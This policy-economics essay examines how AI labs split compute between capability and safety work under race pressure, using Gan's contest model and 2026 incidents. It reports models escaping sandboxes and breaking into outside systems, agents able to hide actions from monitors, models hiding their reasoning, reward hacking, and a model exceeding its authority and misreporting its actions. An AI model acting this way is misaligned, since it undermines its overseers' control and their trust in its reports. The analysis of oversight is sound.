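Gan infers κ rather than measuring it. He assumes that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, sets π at 0.5, and finds the κ that would make that 50 percent share the best choice for each lab.

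The 50 percent is plausible but a little low for some labs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and that Anthropic spent about 60 percent in 2025. Anthropic's share seems to have risen since then. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), at least 66 percent of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. These figures include safety research and describe labs before the takeoff period.

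An error in the assumed research share wouldn't change κ much. If racing labs put only 25 percent into research, the fitted κ is 0.061 and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by 2.1. If they put in 75 percent, κ is 0.082 and the head start multiplies the odds by 2.7.

The assumed risk matters far more. Gan takes the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the three companies from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of controlling AI. He also uses its judgment that strict risk assessments would lower the 75 percent to about 40 to estimate how much a month of research improves safety. His lower-risk case uses 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 as the chance of an AI takeover by 2100.

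The next table compares the two cases. In the second column, the figures for κ, the head start and a doubled B are approximations derived from Gan's equations.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a month when labs race | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Fitted κ | 0.075 | 0.01 |
| Effect of a year's head start on a lab's odds | 2.5 times | 1.1 times |
| Contest's average share of the gap | 65% | 44% |
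| Risk if B doubles | 58% | 20% |
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |

At a 25 percent risk, the labs would choose the same research share even if a year's lead barely affected who won. Hurrying gives up little safety at that risk, so a small reward is enough to make them hurry. The same spending could therefore come from a very decisive contest among labs that expect disaster or a much less decisive one among labs that don't. Below a risk of about 11.8 percent, no κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push the labs' research share past 50 percent. Surveys of AI researchers put the median probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates aren't conditional on labs going through a takeoff at full speed.

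A lab's choice depends on how large its managers believe the risk is. If they privately think the danger is small, their heavy spending on research is not evidence that they think the prize is decisive.

### Fast takeoffs

If the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a research share of 50 percent each lab's best choice. The published forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months, so the period could easily be that short.

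The fit fails because the same 75 percent risk is spread over fewer months, which makes each month of exposure more dangerous. Taking another month adds more than twice as much exposure in a 9-month takeoff as in an 18-month one, while the benefit of extra safety knowledge hardly changes. A month's delay is then worth most when labs put about 16 percent into research, and less if they go faster. A lab whose rivals chose 50 percent would do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing at full speed.

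Decisiveness could instead depend on customers and not on how long the takeoff lasts. With κ held at 0.075, labs choose the maximum research share of 95 percent in takeoffs of 9 and 12 months, and the risk is 77 to 79 percent. In a 36-month takeoff they choose 33 percent, and the risk is 66 percent. The contest's share of the gap stays at 65 or 66 percent throughout. So a fast takeoff makes Gan's estimate of κ unreliable, but not his finding that the contest adds a good deal of risk when the danger is high.

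All the labs in the model are equally strong, and each chooses its research share only once, so the discouragement effect cannot slow any of them down.

### The missing customers

The labs' payoff in the model doesn't include customers, so a lab loses nothing when it stops serving them and can end up using 95 percent of its computing power for capability research.

Anthropic would lose a lot of income if it moved the computing power that serves its customers into research. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on that computing power. Moving it into research would have increased Anthropic's research computing by at most 40 percent. By Gan's formula, raising the research share from 66 to 93 percent brings arrival forward by less than two months. At κ = 0.075, that raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 36 percent. The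 prize would have to be worth several hundred billion dollars to make up for even half a year of lost income.

This omission affects the view that niches soften the rivalry. In the model, a niche slows a lab only through B, which the lab collects at the end. A real niche also brings in revenue every month, but only if the lab keeps enough computing power to serve it. A lab with good customers would therefore put less into research than the model predicts.

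But adding customers would also change the estimate of κ. Anthropic says demand has exceeded its available computing power, so it is already turning away business to do research. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research computing above the revenue the same unit would earn from customers, partly because it wants to stay ahead of rivals. If racing reduces labs' revenue as well as safety, the prize must be larger, or a lead more decisive, than he assumes to explain why labs still put half or more of their computing power into research. Better models also bring in new customers later, though. That would give a lab a reason to do research even without rivals, which pushes the estimate the other way. Gan's companion paper counts the services customers receive, but it models a single regulated lab with no competitors.

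## Safety work on the capability closest to self-improvement

Gan's model does not specify how labs handle safety work once they expect automated research to decide the race. Much of the answer concerns unreleased models. During a test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release, according to OpenAI (2026). A month later, Anthropic described an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

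### What safety work takes from a lab

Safety work on a model that writes code and runs experiments inside a lab takes several forms. Alignment researchers train the model to do what people intend. Testers look for dangerous behaviour before colleagues start using it. Monitors, mostly smaller AI systems, check its reasoning and actions while it works, and security staff limit what it can access. A lab can also slow or stop a training run until the other safety work is ready.

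This safety work uses chips and people that could otherwise advance capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Suppose a lab uses half its computing power for capability research, and two fifths of that runs AI agents. Monitoring the agents would take 4 percent of the lab's total computing power. If all of that came out of capability research, the research share would fall from 50 to 46 percent, and by Gan's formula the lab would finish the takeoff period about two weeks later.

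Safety work also takes staff. In April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped building most new features until early summer. Anthropic therefore took people from both research and work for customers. By contrast, customers don't count in Gan's model, so a lab that could choose its safety share would take the chips for safety only from customers.

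### What each view predicts

If the ability to do AI research decides who wins the race, safety work on the models that do the research sets a lab back further than safety work on anything else. When that work delays a research model by two weeks, it also delays everything the lab builds with the model, whereas the same delay to a video generator loses the lab some video customers.

How much a lab loses from a delay also depends on how far ahead or behind its rivals are. Suppose three labs are competing for a prize of 90, and each month of head start doubles a lab's odds against a rival. (Gan estimates that a month adds only 8 percent to the odds.) One lab considers a safety measure that would delay it by two weeks. The last two columns use the safety-for-speed condition to show how much the measure would have to reduce catastrophe risk for a lab interested only in profit to adopt it.

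| Position of the lab | Lost chance of winning | Fall in risk needed, no other business | Fall in risk needed, safe niche worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ahead of two level rivals | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 0.9 points |
| Level with both rivals | 7.2 points | 22 points | 11 points |
| Six months behind two level rivals | 0.2 points | 29 points | 0.7 points |

For labs with a business to protect, the danger is in near-ties, as the discouragement effect suggests. The leader has room to be careful, and the laggard has little chance of winning to lose by delaying. But a laggard with no other business is the least careful of all. Its chance of winning is below 1 percent, and the delay would reduce that chance by almost a third. At Gan's estimate of decisiveness, a lab that is level with its rival and has a niche business would need only a 1.2-point fall in risk to justify the delay.

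Even if labs settle into niches and compete less intensely, there is a different reason to worry about their research models. A bank can refuse an AI product that leaks its records, and sue if it buys one that does. But the bank never sees the model that runs the lab's experiments, so it can't reward the lab for making that model safe. Milder competition for customers might therefore leave labs careful about their products but not about the models they use internally. Liability does cover some harm from internal models, because anyone whose computers such a model breaks into can also sue.

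Both views thus predict that labs protect their products better than their internal models, but they differ on delays. A lab that thinks research decides the race should be more willing to delay a product launch than a training run, while a lab that depends on customer revenue should be more willing to delay the training run.

### When safety helps the race

One objection is that safety work makes research models more useful. An agent that fakes its results or ignores its instructions is a bad researcher. On this view, the lab that races hardest also has a strong reason to align its models.

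Monitoring can indeed pay for itself. Suppose the same computing power runs either 120 research tasks without monitoring or 100 tasks with it. A fraction c of the results come from cheating. Each such result is worthless, and unless a monitor catches it, staff waste w further tasks following it up. If the monitors catch every case, the monitored lab gets more done when

100(1 − c) > 120(1 − c) − 120cw, and therefore when c > 1/(1 + 6w)

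If a faked result wastes one further task, monitoring speeds up research once 14 percent of results are faked. If it wastes three, 5 percent is enough. Below these rates, monitoring slows research, and the lab needs another reason to do it. The behaviour that could cause a catastrophe presumably occurs in far fewer than 5 percent of cases.

Anthropic's experience suggests that common and rare failures are connected. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in automatically scored environments and learns from its scores. Sometimes it learns to earn the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed this. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other companies' systems, and gave advice on making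 biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had not behaved nearly as badly before this training. A lab that removes reward hacking to get better research may therefore also prevent some much worse behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think reward hacking explains every alignment failure.

Other failures don't harm research. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on this reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. A model that hides its reasoning can still do excellent research, so a lab interested only in results would have little reason to fix the problem. Written reasoning also doesn't always reflect a model's goals (Fortune, 2026).

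Sometimes the same trait makes a model both useful and dangerous. In July, OpenAI described an internal model that worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much the small model changes at each step. OpenAI also cited this exercise as an example of how the internal model's persistence led it to look for ways around its sandbox, where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user.

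OpenAI faced this conflict again with GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and preventing it from taking unauthorised actions.

Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with decoys, in which a model that can't solve a hacking task may attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to attack outside suppliers in its own simulations. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports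 that GPT-6.1 then showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. If racing reliably rewarded alignment, progress would probably be steadier.

Automated research could also speed up safety research. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude develop methods for reducing alignment failures, and called the findings encouraging. It acknowledged that the failures were narrower than those in real products, that the tests were only proxies for real misalignment, and that it hadn't checked whether the improvements would survive extensive RL training on other tasks. The last limit is important here because racing labs keep increasing this kind of training.

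AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, because some alignment failures are so rare or so new that no benchmark exists for them. If capability research runs twice as fast and safety research one and a half times as fast, a lab reaches each level of capability with a quarter less safety knowledge than it would have otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh find that when risk rises in proportion to capability's lead over safety, firms still race if the risk is low enough, even if safety research moves almost as fast as capability research.

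### Before the summer of 2026

Anthropic delayed some of its work for safety reasons before it knew of any incident. In February, it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. It discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version. In April, it stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were building them faster than anyone could check them. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

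One would expect these measures from a lab that treats safety as part of good research, since faulty environments also produce worse models. Security work that month also protected Anthropic's lead. The company thought Mythos had become a target for well-resourced attackers, and a rival that stole the model would catch up at once.

Research models and test environments were less well protected than products. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest and left some other training and test runs unmonitored. Anthropic's April security work overlooked evaluations, especially those that outside organisations ran for it. In one such evaluation that month, a Claude model got into a real computer system. Nobody noticed for about three months, according to a letter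 to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months without the filters that stop released models from helping to build biological weapons.

Part of this gap is explained by the fact that, to measure how well a model can hack, testers have to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. That doesn't explain why nobody watched the tests closely. Both views predicted this neglect, so we can't tell from it whether labs were afraid of losing time or had no customers to answer to.

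### The pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its strongest models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused RL training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave priority to safety and alignment research as it moved work into more secure environments.

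A second cause overlapped with the first and involved GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

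Anthropic at first took a different position, saying on 14 August that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, the company disclosed that it had stopped its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and that some were still waiting for a manual review. By then, Anthropic had admitted three cases in which Claude models got into real systems, and the UK institute had reported another in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

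OpenAI paused again after 20 September. A research model that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under rules OpenAI announced in August, staff had to stop a run after a top-priority alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Either this alert had a lower priority or somebody didn't follow the rule.

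OpenAI stopped training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools. During the pause, it sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

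In the same weeks, OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model had sometimes exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users.

OpenAI gave up a product permanently but paused a training programme for only 11 days. The difference could reflect more concern for its research than for its customers, but the two problems also needed different fixes. Better isolation can contain a model that escapes, while a model that misleads its users needs retraining. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.2 within weeks, so it gave up less than a whole generation of products.

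### Incidents, rules or competition

The timing suggests that incidents caused most of the pauses. OpenAI's came right after models had escaped, as did Anthropic's in August. Anthropic started searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, and says the disclosure prompted the search.

Rules mattered less, but they had some effect. The Preparedness Framework slowed Astra's development even though Astra had not been involved in an accident. But OpenAI wrote the framework, judged for itself whether the model met it, and was already rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). None of the labs' accounts of these pauses mentions a law that required them.

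Anthropic had loosened its main safety rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer stop development over inadequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The table above shows why a lab might want this condition. Waiting two weeks lowers a lab's chance of winning by 1.2 points if it is six months ahead and by 7.2 points if it is level with its rivals. The condition is the clearest written evidence from 2026 that competition limits what a lab will promise.

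It also means the promise lapses when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest in the contest models. Anthropic would answer that a careful lab can do more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping while others go on. That is true only if its presence makes its rivals more careful, or if stopping would let a more reckless lab win.

Anthropic paused more than the condition suggests. It doesn't appear to have waited for a lead before it froze its environments in April or stopped the riskier ones in August. But these pauses were partial, and the condition concerns stopping development altogether, which Anthropic never did.

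Competition might still have kept the pauses short. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days. If they had delayed the whole company by that long, a lab tied with two rivals would have lost about 1 percentage point of its chance of winning at Gan's estimate of decisiveness. If each month of head start doubled a lab's odds of winning, its chance would have fallen from 33 to 22 percent. A company that believed this would be unlikely to stop for 25 days to repair its security unless it thought the danger was enormous.

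So the pauses are modest evidence that OpenAI's managers don't see the race as that decisive. The evidence is only modest because smaller training runs continued and Anthropic's pause probably overlapped with OpenAI's, which reduced what either lost to the other. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, so a second break-in might have hurt them more with investors than a few weeks of lost research.

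### Rules on pace

A rule that binds every lab removes the main disadvantage in the table, because no lab falls behind. Gan finds that such a rule reduces risk far more than one lab's restraint or extra safety work. But it would have to cover what labs do internally. If a government only required tests before release, labs would keep their best models internal for longer, which makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

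Their model probably understates the problem because they assume that an internal AI model creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while being tested, and OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

Labs that agree on a pace among themselves could break competition law. Gan cites US guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of joint research and shared standards case by case, which makes safety standards less legally risky than agreements about prices or output. Anthropic wants an industry-wide mechanism that is "lawful, verifiable, effective", which it distinguishes from a pause by a single company. Critics object that government limits would mostly protect today's leading firms and their profits. They have a point, because a rule that kept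 newcomers out would leave the prize to the labs already competing for it.

A common rule also doesn't reduce the reward for cheating, because a lab that secretly speeds up improves its odds just as much as before.

### Outside evaluators and shared incident reports

Verification therefore needs people inside the labs. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found several weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Evaluators can show a lab what its own staff missed, and with regular access they could tell rivals whether the lab is keeping to an agreed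 pace, but they can't make it act on their findings.

Publishing an accident report hurts a lab's position in the race much less than publishing a discovery. Rivals learn from an accident report where to look for a weakness, but little about how to train a better model. When OpenAI disclosed its July failure, Anthropic found three of its own, including the one that had gone unnoticed since April. Publishing these reports might embarrass a company about to sell shares, which is a reason to require every lab to do it.

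### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies don't have to publish their audit results, though they suggest in the accord that turning the steps into law later may make sense.

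On 3 December, the companies met officials and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for the controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet. The controls should keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which was the problem in nearly all of the summer's incidents.

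The Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, but it could still help with the internal models that customers never see. Suppose monitoring delays a lab by two weeks, as in the earlier example. A lab that accepts this delay alone falls behind, but it keeps its position if its main rivals accept the same delay. Shared minimum standards could therefore persuade labs to adopt protections that each would refuse by itself, even without a rule on pace.

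This works only if each lab believes that the others are actually doing the safety work. The Accord sets no penalties, the companies choose their own auditors, and a lab can't read its rivals' audits. Labs could partly fix this by publishing what share of their internal model use their monitors cover, which would reveal nothing about how they train their models.

### Sharing the prize

Labs would also be more careful if losing the race were less bad for them. In the example of the two-week delay, suppose the winner keeps 50 of the prize of 90 and the other two labs get 20 each. A lab that is level with its rivals and has no other business would then accept the delay if it lowered risk by 7 points, instead of 22. The change is largest for the lab six months behind, which would require a fall of only 0.3 points instead of 29, because it now has something to lose.

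Google's stake in Anthropic shares the prize too, but on a much smaller scale. Suppose the stake is a tenth, and a two-week delay lowers Google's chance of winning by 7.2 points, half of which go to Anthropic. Google loses 6.5 and gets back 0.3 through its shares. Anthropic has no stake in Google, so its own reason to hurry doesn't change.
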